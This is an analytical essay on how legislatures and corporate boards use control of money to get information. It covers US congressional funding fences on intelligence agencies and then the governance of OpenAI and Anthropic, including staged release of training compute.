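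The House passed the bill by voice vote that same day, a member of the intelligence committee wrote on Daily Kos, a liberal political website. The member complained that the bill was "languishing in the Senate", and it never became law. The agencies kept spending under the catch-all clauses in the appropriations bills, so the failure of these two bills had little effect on them.

### Undisclosed programmes on unidentified phenomena

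Congress did enact a restriction of this kind in the intelligence provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024. It barred spending on highly restricted activities involving unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs, unless the Director of National Intelligence had given the details to the relevant committees and to congressional leaders. A former intelligence officer had told a House subcommittee in 2023 that the government was hiding programmes to recover and study crashed craft.

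The provision did not set a percentage. It barred all funding for an activity unless officials had disclosed the activity.

It is very hard to tell whether this accomplished anything. In March 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates sightings reported finding no evidence of the alleged programmes. If the office was right, officials had nothing to disclose and the provision could not have produced any information. If it was wrong, the people hiding the programme were also the people best placed to know that someone was breaking the law. In either case, an outsider would see no disclosures. The Syrian case was easier to judge because members knew that the strike had happened, knew roughly what information they were missing and could tell when they had received it.

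### The defense secretary's travel budget

The next two fences come from defense legislation and concern the armed services committees. They are useful comparisons, but these committees do much more of their work in public than the intelligence committees do. Congress has also passed their defense authorization bill every year for decades, so a fence in that bill is more likely to become law.

In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were smuggling drugs. Members of Congress wanted to see the recordings, especially of the first attack, on September 2, in which a second strike killed survivors of the initial strike. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which the President signed in December 2025, withheld 25% of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the department gave congressional committees unedited video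 of the strikes.

Two days before the President signed the act, Hegseth said that the armed services committees would see the full video of the September 2 attack, but the public would not. The fence may have helped, since the House had already passed the bill and the Senate was about to. However, the committees had also opened inquiries into the attack, and newspapers had been reporting on it for weeks, so Hegseth would have been under pressure to show the recording even if the bill had not withheld part of his travel budget.

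The offer was also narrower than the demand, because Hegseth was talking about one video and the act covered the strikes in general. Letting members watch a recording also gives them less than handing it to their committee, whose staff could replay it and compare it with other recordings.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed holding back 75% for fiscal 2027. The increase suggests that the committee had not received everything it wanted, which is evidence that the first fence was not a clear success. The proposal is not binding unless both chambers pass it and the President signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

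The first fence may have had little effect by then. The fiscal year starts in October, so if the secretary's travel costs ran evenly through the year, the 75% that was not withheld would have lasted until the end of June 2026. At the same rate of spending, a 75% fence would start to matter after three months, around New Year. The committee may therefore have been fixing a weakness in the first fence as well as expressing annoyance.

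### Overdue election reports

A House committee amendment in July 2026 would withhold part of the budget of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence over election reports that the office had failed to deliver on time. At the committee stage, it did not yet withhold any money. Of all these cases, it is the closest to the ordinary use of a fence, because the committee wanted particular documents that were already due and targeted the office responsible for them. If the amendment became law, the committee could easily check whether the reports had arrived, but not necessarily whether they were complete or candid.

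The table sets out the six cases.

| Case | What Congress demanded | Money held back | Did it become law? | What Congress received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2008 intelligence bill, section 328 | A briefing for every intelligence committee member on the Syrian site | 70% of one classified budget line | No: vetoed in March 2008, override failed | A briefing in April 2008, after the fence had died and hours before public release |
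| Fiscal 2009 intelligence bill, section 105 | A briefing for every member on all current covert actions | 75% of covert-action money | No: passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Nothing that can be credited to the fence |
| Fiscal 2024 limits on unidentified phenomena | Details of any restricted programmes | All money for undisclosed activities | Yes | Unclear, and there may have been nothing to disclose |
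| Fiscal 2026 defense act | Unedited video of strikes on boats | 25% of the defense secretary's travel budget | Yes | A promise, just before the act was signed, to show the committees one video |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 defense proposal | More than the first fence had produced, to judge by the increase | 75% | Proposed in committee, June 2026 | Nothing yet at that stage |
| House committee amendment on election reports | Overdue reports from the intelligence director's office | Part of the office's budget | Proposed in committee, July 2026 | Nothing yet at that stage |

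### Judging a tool by its public cases

Congress enacted only two of these fences, and outsiders can identify a disclosure that followed only one of them. That is a weak record for a power that Hamilton thought would produce the information quickly. But these cases are an unusual sample, so the table can't be used to estimate a success rate.

A committee normally asks in private first. An agency that expects a fence on its funds may hand over the documents before anyone drafts one, and neither side then has much reason to publicize it. Disputes tend to become public when private requests have failed, as they did for months over Syria. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent stubborn agencies and especially sensitive secrets.

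Suppose, for illustration, that the committees make 100 demands and hint each time that money is at stake. They publish fences in ten of these disputes and get the information in two. Outsiders would see a success rate of 20%, regardless of how the other 90 disputes ended. If the agencies quietly gave way in 80 of those, the true rate would be 82%. If they gave way in only 20, and the committees quietly gave up on the other 70, it would be 22%.

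The 82% would still overstate the threat's effect. If the agencies would have answered 60 of the 100 demands without any hint about money, the threat accounts for only 22 answers. Bond's and Wyden's examples suggest that the number answered anyway could be large, since senators sometimes get answers by asking repeatedly.

The public record may also be missing classified fences, because the committees could attach a condition to money in the classified annex without the public learning of it. Section 329 of the vetoed fiscal 2008 bill would have turned every report requirement in that year's annex into law, and the White House complained that changing any of them would then require a new law. It is unknown how many of those requirements had money attached or how often the agencies met them.

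Even when a disclosure is public, the participants may disagree about what caused it. A committee that has fenced money would like the credit, while an administration would prefer to say that it cooperated freely, partly to avoid setting a precedent. Bush, for instance, wrote in the veto message that the executive branch "voluntarily" gave Congress much of the information about interrogation, and recommended "customary practices and arrangements" over legislation. An official who had given in to a threat would probably use similar words.

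Older history gives some support to Hamilton. Secrecy News cites a 2001 study by Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service, who found that Congress had used its control of money to extract documents from Presidents since the earliest years of the republic. Presidents sometimes had to surrender papers they considered confidential to get money for programmes they wanted. The method therefore probably works at least sometimes, though these disputes did not involve modern intelligence agencies.

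A fence that was in force, with a known date when the available money would run out, would provide better evidence. If officials refused for months and then delivered the material shortly before that date, the fence would be the most likely explanation. The fiscal 2026 travel fence could in principle provide such a test, but an outsider would need to know how fast the secretary's office was spending and what it gave the committees each month.

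## What the leverage depends on, and how it fails

Hamilton's advice to withhold the money takes a good deal for granted about the agency, the money and Congress itself. Written out in full, the argument is that an overseer who controls an organisation's money can get its information, provided that:

1. the organisation has no other source of money;
2. the overseer can withhold part of the money without destroying what it wants to protect;
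3. the organisation has to keep coming back to ask for money;
4. the overseer knows enough to ask for the right information;
5. the organisation believes the threat, and the overseer can enforce it.

Each of these conditions has failed at least once in the history of American intelligence. In at least one case, cutting off funding left Congress knowing less than before.

### Money from somewhere else

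By December 1981 the CIA was helping the Contras, armed opponents of Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987). Congress responded with the Boland amendments, a series of restrictions named after Edward Boland, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. The first, in December 1982, forbade spending for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. A year later Congress capped support for the Contras at $24 million. In October 1984 it barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from giving the Contras any military support.

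The Reagan administration had prepared for this. In February 1984 Robert McFarlane, the President's national security adviser, suggested that other countries could fund the Contras. Within months Saudi Arabia had agreed to give $1 million a month, and Oliver North, a Marine officer on McFarlane's staff, arranged a secret bank account to receive it. The investigators' full report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), found that the October cut-off caused the Contras no immediate crisis, and McFarlane testified that there "wasn't any need" for funds at the time. By early 1986 the administration had raised about $34 million from other countries, and private donors had given more.

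The cut-off also moved the operation out of the committees' sight. The CIA had to report to them, but North worked for the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the President. According to the Levin Center (2022), the President's Intelligence Oversight Board concluded that the council was not an intelligence agency and that the ban did not apply to it. In 1985 Hamilton, who had succeeded Boland as chairman, asked McFarlane about press reports of North's activities. McFarlane assured the committee that the council's staff had obeyed the law. In 1988 he pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress.

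Congress has since narrowed the gap. In 1985 it barred officials from making aid to another country conditional on that country's helping the Contras, and in 1991 it amended section 3094 to cover money from outside appropriations. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, thought the Constitution had never allowed officials to spend such money without Congress's consent. But a ban on outside funding works only if somebody notices the funding, and the people who knew about the Contras' outside funding were lying about it.

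The size of the agencies protects Congress's control better than these laws do. Even adjusted for inflation, $34 million would fund the National Intelligence Program for less than a day at the level requested for fiscal 2027. No foreign government or donor is likely to replace the budget of a large agency. Congress's control is weakest over small operations that need few staff and little equipment, including some of the covert actions it most wants to know about.

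### Withholding a part without wrecking the whole

The committees generally want intelligence agencies to succeed. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2007 hearing where Hamilton testified, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that oversight guards against two dangers: agencies may become too powerful and break the law, or they may become too weak to protect the country. A fence mainly addresses the first danger and can worsen the second. In his opening statement, Bond warned that an intelligence failure over the next decade and beyond could kill millions of people. A senator who believes that will be reluctant to stop a collection programme to get a briefing.

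Members also take a greater political risk by suspending a programme than by tolerating a missed briefing. If an attack followed the suspension, the public would soon learn which members had suspended the programme, whereas few voters would ever hear that a committee had not been briefed. Agencies can work this out too, so they fear the threat of suspension less.

Congress makes the problem harder by putting most intelligence money in the defense bill. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* draws on interviews with more than 80 officials, legislators and congressional staff. One staff member said there was "no way" that an unhappy intelligence committee would hold up the entire defense appropriation. Holding it up would delay money for the armed forces over a dispute about one secret programme.

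A separate intelligence appropriation would let Congress hold up intelligence funding without holding up defense funding. The 9/11 Commission recommended one in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, has argued that secrecy is no longer a reason to avoid one, because the total intelligence budget is now public. But the Congressional Research Service reports that some intelligence officials like the present arrangement because it has let their budget grow without much notice.

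Some programmes are hard to divide even when Congress can single them out. If a committee withholds a quarter of the money for a satellite, the satellite may be late and cost more. A travel budget is much easier to divide, because officials spend it one trip at a time and can usually make a cancelled trip later. Cutting it also directly affects the official who can release the information. This probably explains why the armed services committees chose the defense secretary's travel when they wanted the recordings of the boat strikes.

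The drawback is that the official may be able to do without the money Congress can safely withhold. A secretary might hand over a report to keep a few foreign trips, but not a document that could end a career or lead to a prosecution. The committee can increase the pressure by withholding a larger share or adding other office expenses, as the Senate committee tried to do in 2026. Eventually, though, it has to threaten something it values too.

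### Having to ask again

Congress has appropriated money a year at a time since its first session. The practice came from the English Parliament, which after the revolution of 1688 granted revenue for short periods so that the monarch would have to keep summoning it. An agency that ignores a committee this year has to face it again next year, when the committee can cut a favourite programme or attach new conditions. To avoid this kind of retaliation, agencies have long sought the committees' agreement before moving money around, even where the law requires only notice.

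A committee that wants to keep up pressure through a funding bill will usually have to persuade both chambers to renew its condition each year, because the courts and GAO presume that a provision in an appropriations act lasts only for that act's fiscal year. In one case a federal appeals court read a housing provision this way even though Congress had included the word "hereafter".

Stopgap funding weakens the yearly cycle. When Congress has not agreed on appropriations by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies for weeks or months at about the previous year's rate and generally under the same conditions. New conditions are harder to add because leaders want to pass the bill quickly. The agency also gets money before Congress has finished judging its new request. Starting the year this way is now normal. In July 2026 Senate leaders were already preparing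 a stopgap for October, according to fedbudgetguy, a newsletter that tracks budget disputes.

The intelligence committees have also gone years at a time without getting an authorization bill enacted. Rockefeller told the 2007 hearing that their bill was the first to pass the Senate in three years, which was "huge news to us, absolutely huge". Bush vetoed it four months later. The agencies still had to ask Congress for money every year during this period, but they needed approval only from the appropriators.

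Since then the intelligence committees have often attached their bill to the yearly defense authorization act, which is how the limits related to unidentified phenomena became law. This has largely restored the cycle, but it requires the cooperation of the armed services committees.

An agency can also keep operating after its overseers refuse it money if it has enough left over from earlier years. In the mid-1990s the National Reconnaissance Office had accumulated a large surplus, and its overseers did not know how large it was.

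### Knowing what to ask for

The government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, its spy satellite agency, secret until 1992. In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Dennis DeConcini and John Warner, announced that the agency was building a headquarters near Dulles airport, outside Washington, for more than $300 million. They complained that it had not told them the full cost, although Congress had been funding the project for years.

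Officials replied that they had given the committee information about the building. A joint review by the CIA and the Defense Department found no intent to mislead Congress, but criticised the office's budget documents, which had not clearly presented the project as one item with one total. So the committee either did not receive the information in a usable form or failed to piece it together. Either way, it had the power to refuse the money but didn't know there was anything to refuse.

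A bigger surprise came in 1995, when newspapers reported that the office had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money. Later estimates approached $4 billion. Satellite programmes need some money in hand because contractors take years to finish the work, but the office held far more than overseers had understood. The heads of the CIA and the Defense Department removed its director and deputy director in February 1996. Before the balances were known, a committee that cut the office's budget to punish it might have hurt it far less than expected.

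Zegart argues that Congress is badly placed to catch this sort of thing. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. The House limits how long members can serve on its intelligence committee, and in the Congress of 1993–1994, when the headquarters affair broke, 11 of the committee's 19 members were new. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of members came in to read the classified material. By Zegart's count, the Senate committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's grew by 59%. (Bond gave the Senate committee almost 50 professional staff in 2007, so the two may have counted differently.)

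Outside auditors could help, but GAO has had limited access to intelligence agencies. Zegart found that about 1,000 GAO employees held top secret clearances, but only 73 held the additional clearance required for the most sensitive work. A 2010 law reaffirmed GAO's authority to audit the agencies at Congress's request. The Director of National Intelligence then issued a directive promising cooperation except on "intelligence capabilities and activities", which covers much of what an intelligence agency does. The 2010 law also set up inspectors general at the reconnaissance office and several other agencies, and the committees receive their reports.

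Overseers can ask about secrets they don't know exist by demanding a complete list, as the House did in 2008 when it asked about every current covert action. They can then use the list to decide what to ask next. Scrutiny of one item can also lead to others, as when the dispute over the reconnaissance office's building drew attention to the rest of the office's finances. But a committee that asks for everything has to trust the agency that the list is complete. Without an auditor or an informant, it may not notice what the agency has left out.

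### Making the threat believable

#### Two sets of committees

An intelligence committee can threaten to cut a programme, but the appropriators may pay for it anyway. Zegart told the 2007 hearing that one official called this the two-parent approach: "If mom says no, go to dad."

Bond described a collection programme, first proposed in 2000, that successive leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee from both parties had opposed. Two outside panels, the agency's own technical advisers and the first Director of National Intelligence all recommended ending it, but it survived for years and cost billions of dollars. This was probably the satellite programme that Rockefeller denounced on the Senate floor in 2004, after the committee had voted twice to cancel it and the appropriators had overruled both votes. Its expected cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, according to press reports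 that Zegart cites, and it could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. If the committee could not stop a programme that so many experts considered wasteful, an agency had little reason to fear losing a good one for withholding a document.

Section 3094 should prevent this, but in years without an authorization act, a catch-all clause in the appropriations bill "deemed" all the bill's intelligence money to be specifically authorized. That removed the intelligence committees' veto. The veto still matters when an authorization bill looks likely to pass. Hours before the 2007 hearing, worried intelligence officials were calling Bond's staff about money that had been appropriated but might not be authorized.

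The 9/11 Commission's proposal to give the intelligence committees both powers would have closed off the second parent. Aftergood (2007), in *Intelligence Oversight Deflected by Appropriators*, describes a later attempt, a bill introduced in the month of the hearing. Congress has preferred smaller measures:

- In February 2007 the Senate committees signed an agreement to share staff access and consult each other before deciding on intelligence money. Nine months later Bond, who sat on both, said that it had achieved nothing. The appropriators had invited the intelligence staff to one meeting, and showed their decisions to the committee too late for it to influence them.
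- Also in 2007, the House set up a panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members. It could only make recommendations, and the House abolished it in 2011.

Zegart argues that the split persists because it serves the members who would have to end it. A seat on an appropriations committee brings power inside Congress and often money for a member's district, while voters rarely notice intelligence oversight and cannot see most of it. In 2004 the Senate rejected the commission's proposal by 73 votes to 24, and all but one of the appropriators voted against it. The exception, Mike DeWine, also sat on the Intelligence Committee and would have kept the power through that seat.

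The appropriators' votes fit this explanation well. But the Appropriations Committee had only 29 members, so about 45 of the votes against came from senators with no seat on it to protect. Some may have feared offending the appropriators. Others may have accepted the argument that two committees are harder for an agency to win over than one. Congress had already concentrated great power in one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the commission took as a model. Congress abolished that committee in 1977, partly because members thought it had become too involved in promoting atomic energy to oversee it. A merged intelligence committee could make a more credible threat than today's committees can, but its members might become too sympathetic to the agencies to make one.

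Secrecy and workload both help the agencies bypass the intelligence committees. A senator who dislikes an item in the open part of the defense bill can attack it on the floor and offer an amendment, but a member of the intelligence committee usually can't describe a secret item in public. The appropriators have little time to examine what the agencies tell them. In fiscal 2010 the Senate's defense subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion each. Bond recalled the subcommittee approving a defense bill of nearly half a trillion dollars in about 20 minutes.

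#### The January 2018 provision

In January 2018 Congress ended a government shutdown with a three-week funding law. One clause let agencies transfer and spend intelligence money "notwithstanding" the requirement for prior authorization. Richard Burr, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that the agencies could now spend money as they saw fit. "If you neuter the committee, you neuter our oversight," he said. FAS (2018) recounts that Burr and the committee's vice chairman, Mark Warner, tried to change the clause, but Thad Cochran, the chairman of the Appropriations Committee, blocked them. Cochran said the wording was exactly what the administration had requested.

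An unnamed congressional staff member told the Washington Examiner that the clause mainly concerned missile defense and gave the agencies no blank check. That may well be right, and three weeks is a short time, but the episode still weakens the committees' threats because it showed how easily others could suspend their main legal power. The White House budget office asked for the change, one chairman agreed, and the bill was too urgent for the committee to stop.

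#### An executive that would rather not spend

In 2007, Senator Russell Feingold asked Hamilton what Congress should do if an administration ignored Congress's control of money. Feingold said the Bush administration had recently stated in writing that it would disregard Congress's budget decisions on one classified programme. Hamilton replied, "I'd withhold the money," which repeated the advice but didn't answer the question. The question has become more pressing since 2025.

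The newer disputes concern impoundment, a President's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a President propose cancelling money and hold it back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the President must release the money. In a "pocket rescission", the President sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up.

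President Trump used this method on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025. A federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but in September the Supreme Court let it keep $4 billion frozen. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump tried to cancel another $810 million for health, education and other programmes. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports that GAO ruled within days that this violated budget law. States and others sued, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026), and one judge temporarily stopped $56 million of housing money from expiring.

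It is unclear who can make a President comply. The Supreme Court indicated in its 2025 order that outside groups probably cannot sue under the 1974 act. GAO can sue, but as of October 2026 it had not, despite finding more than half a dozen violations since Trump's second term began. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said that GAO's acting head was understandably wary of suing without Congress's direct approval. The White House maintains that GAO's findings do not bind it. Congress put dozens of new spending controls into its funding package in early 2026, but the President's budget office announced that none of them limited its authority. The Senate had rejected a permanent ban on pocket rescissions that January.

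A fence gives Congress leverage when the executive wants to spend money that Congress can withhold. In the impoundment disputes, Congress wants the money spent and the President does not. A fence puts less pressure on an executive that might have left the money unspent anyway.

In the earlier invented example, managers who refused to explain a failed operation ran a 50% risk of losing $100 million, an expected cost of $50 million. If the administration cares little for the programme and values the fenced money at only $20 million, the expected cost of refusing falls to $10 million, and the administration will refuse to disclose anything even mildly embarrassing.

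A fence could even help such an administration. Suppose the President wants to shrink an office, and Congress bars that office from spending part of its budget until it delivers a report. The President can leave the report unwritten, and the money stays unspent without a pocket rescission or lawsuit. The July 2026 amendment on election reports runs some risk of this, because in 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to cut the staff of the office targeted by the amendment by more than 40%.

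The problem does not extend to everything the agencies do. The administration has mostly refused to spend on foreign aid, health and education, while asking for more intelligence money overall. It presumably still wants money for satellites and for the defense secretary's travel. Congress can still pressure this executive by fencing money the executive values, but it can no longer assume that the executive would mind losing any given appropriation.

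Enforcement is a more general worry. Agencies have respected fences largely because a violation would bring a GAO finding and trouble in the next budget. If an administration disregards GAO and Congress does not retaliate, officials may start to doubt that spending fenced money would have consequences either.

### The conditions as tests

None of the five conditions is peculiar to spy agencies or to Congress. They can be put as questions about any organisation whose overseers hope to use money to get information:

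1. **Other money:** If the overseer stopped paying, how long could the organisation carry on with its reserves, earnings, loans or gifts?
2. **A usable part:** Can the overseer withhold something that management wants while leaving alone the work that the overseer wants done?
3. **Recurrence:** When does the organisation next have to ask for money, and what happens by default if nobody reaches a decision?
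4. **Knowledge:** Could the overseer name the information it needs, and would it notice if part of that information were missing?
5. **Credibility:** Can anyone else overrule the refusal, who would enforce it, and does management want the money badly enough to give way?

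## Whether a board's control of the budget gives it leverage

A company's board meets the first of these tests better than Congress does. Congress has to worry that foreign governments or private donors will supply money it has refused, but everything an AI company earns, borrows or raises belongs to the company, and the board has legal authority over all of it. Management has no lawful way to pay for a training run that the board has refused to fund. The other four tests are harder for a board to meet.

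### What a board can decide

Board budget authority is a board's power to approve, change or refuse the company's spending plan, and to require its consent before managers commit large sums. It differs from three other powers that often come up in the same discussions:

- Shareholders, including the Foundation and the trust, appoint the directors.
- The board can dismiss the chief executive.
- Each director can inspect the company's records, for any purpose reasonably related to a director's job, and can ask a court to enforce that right.

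OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The law does not mention an annual budget. Boards approve one because bylaws, internal policies or agreements with investors call for it, or out of habit. The budget may list compute only as a total, which managers later divide among projects, so a director can vote for the budget without voting on a particular training run.

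A board can delegate nearly all its powers, including control of spending, to a committee of one or more directors. The committee can't change the bylaws or approve mergers and other matters that by law must go to shareholders. Otherwise, directors act by majority vote, so a director who suspects that management is hiding something can demand the records alone but needs a majority to freeze spending.

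Boards seldom withhold part of a budget to get information, mainly because they have more direct methods. A board can give orders to a chief executive and dismiss one, whereas Congress cannot give orders to the director of the NSA or remove one without an impeachment. If managers refuse to hand over a report, the directors can order whoever wrote it to provide it, and dismiss anyone who obstructs them. Withholding money would also slow down the company that the directors are supposed to serve.

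Short of rejecting a proposal, boards routinely send it back and ask for better figures before they vote. Managers rarely take this as a punishment, since they expected to need approval anyway. It is the closest equivalent in ordinary company life to a fence, a legislative provision that withholds money until an agency meets a condition.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

Neither the Foundation nor the trust has a published power to approve, suspend or reserve the company's ordinary spending. The Foundation comes closer.

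The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state accepted OpenAI's reorganisation. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines or stated mission, to sell itself or its material assets, to issue more of the Foundation's special shares, to create other shares that vote on directors, or to alter its charter in ways that single out the Foundation for harm. The list does not include the annual budget or data centre leases of any size.

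A contract with the company gives the Foundation's safety committee a separate right to approve company actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release. "Developing" might cover a large training run, and refusing to approve one would in effect suspend spending on it. Outsiders can't tell whether the term reaches that far. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

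The memorandum also requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use these resources for its own oversight, but the memorandum does not let it set aside part of the company's budget for the company's safety teams. The Foundation may not have used the resources for oversight yet. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

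Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and can already vote on its budget, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the year after the reorganisation. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and has the right to observe the company's board meetings, and Paul Christiano, who is a non-voting observer. They answer only to the Foundation but have no vote on the company's budget. To use the budget as leverage, the other nine would have to hold up spending they had helped approve.

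Anthropic's trust works almost entirely through its choice of directors, because its special stock generally carries no other votes, according to Anthropic's filing. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing describes the trustees as having no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. This fits Anthropic's earlier account in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes a body meant to matter at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company.

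The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). loops gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, and presumes the notice is meant to let the trust's directors try to stop the action. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Some of those rules could conceivably cover spending.

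| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and remove directors | All of them | A majority |
| Approve the company's budget | No published power | No published power |
| Suspend spending | Possibly, if its safety committee's approval right covers training runs | Only through the directors it elects |
| Reserve money for the company's safety teams | No published power | No published power |

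In October 2026 one of the trust's board seats was vacant, so the trust held only half of the filled seats. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he might have cast the deciding vote if the directors had split evenly over withholding money from management. Mowshowitz adds that the structure in the filing lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

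The companies could give either body more control. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to sign a contract that requires a shareholder's consent for specified actions. OpenAI could use such a contract to require the Foundation's approval for large training budgets, and Anthropic could do the same for the trust.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors found that their formal authority gave them little power without the support of others. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation, and investors had no vote on it. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The dispute was partly about what the board was told. Helen Toner, one of the four, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

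Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it as computing on Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI trained and ran its models. Investors pressed for Altman's return. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, to Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left.

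Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors used their power to dismiss and never tried to withhold money, so this was only an indirect test of budget authority. But they had trouble with all five conditions. They controlled OpenAI's money, but Microsoft was ready to pay the same people to do much the same work elsewhere. Dismissing a chief executive is all or nothing, so they could not use that power in part. Altman needed nothing approved by the board that weekend, while the board needed hundreds of employees to keep coming to work. The directors had also struggled to find out what was happening in the company. And once the staff threatened to leave,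 few people believed that the board would let the company lose them rather than back down.

A hold on spending might have worked better than dismissing Altman. Suppose the directors had told him that the next big training run would wait until they received certain documents. The staff would not have lost their leader, and Microsoft would have had no dismissed executive to hire. Altman would have had to decide whether withholding the documents was worth a public fight. But the board would still have needed someone to enforce the hold, and the people who paid the bills and ran the computers reported to Altman.

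Employees might also side with the overseers in a future dispute. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. If a committee held back compute because of a danger those employees recognised, it could expect more sympathy than the directors received in 2023, when they gave staff almost no specifics.

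### Releasing compute in stages

The best case for budget leverage sets aside the annual budget and concentrates on one large training run at a time. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI startups. Such a committee would have real leverage if it also had to release the compute. It could work like this:

1. Before a run above a certain size, management gives the committee a plan. The plan sets out the tests for each stage and the results that would stop the run. The committee then releases enough compute for the first stage.
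2. Partway through the stage, the safety team tests a saved copy of the model and briefs the committee directly.
3. The committee votes to release the next stage, release it with conditions, or hold it.
4. If the committee has not voted when the stage ends, the software that assigns work to the chips stops the run.

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and costs $5 million a day, with stages of 20, 40 and 40 days. The safety team tests the model on day 12 and briefs the committee on day 17. If the briefing is complete and the committee is satisfied, training continues without a break. If management withholds some of the results until day 30, the run loses ten days, and the idle chips cost $50 million, a tenth of the run's total cost. Management could recover some of that money by using the chips to serve customers, but the model would still be ten days late.

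The committee could apply this pressure in small amounts. Directors who would never dismiss a chief executive over a missing test report might well delay a training run for a few days. Compute is also easier to withhold safely than money for a satellite, because other teams can use the chips in the meantime. A training run matters far more to an AI company's managers than travel does to a defense secretary, so they would concede more to keep it going.

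A large training run can resume after an interruption. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI paused some training and testing in 2026 as its Astra model approached the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. Management chose to pause, so the episode is not evidence that a committee could have imposed the pause.

Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman is more encouraging on that point. He said that the safety committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays "many other times". He reported no pushback. Those delays concerned models awaiting the committee's review rather than compute for training, and Kolter was describing his own committee. Still, managers who know they need a committee's approval apparently do give it data without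 a public dispute.

Companies can also set a stricter condition than Congress, which cannot make an agency wait for a committee's approval. A Delaware board can require its safety committee to vote for releasing the compute, so management could not obtain it just by submitting a superficial report.

The full board could normally take this power back by majority vote. To make the rule last, a company would have to put it in the charter, or in a contract with the Foundation or the trust. Managers might also split one run into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold. Counting all the compute that goes into a model and its successors would make that harder.

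### The audit committee's right to funds

US law already gives one board committee a guaranteed claim on company money. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which generally requires companies listed on American exchanges to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires the outside auditor, sets the auditor's pay, and can hire lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay for all of them and for the committee's ordinary running costs. The committee decides how much funding is appropriate, so management cannot underfund it.

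This rule funds the overseer but doesn't let it withhold money from management. An audit committee that can't get a document has no special power to stop the company building a factory. It can send in forensic accountants at the company's expense, and they may find the document or work out what was in it. Managers do have one strong reason to cooperate, but it doesn't come from the committee's budget. A listed company must publish audited accounts, and an auditor who lacks evidence can refuse to approve them.

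The rule will apply to Anthropic when its shares start trading. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's other requirements. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee.

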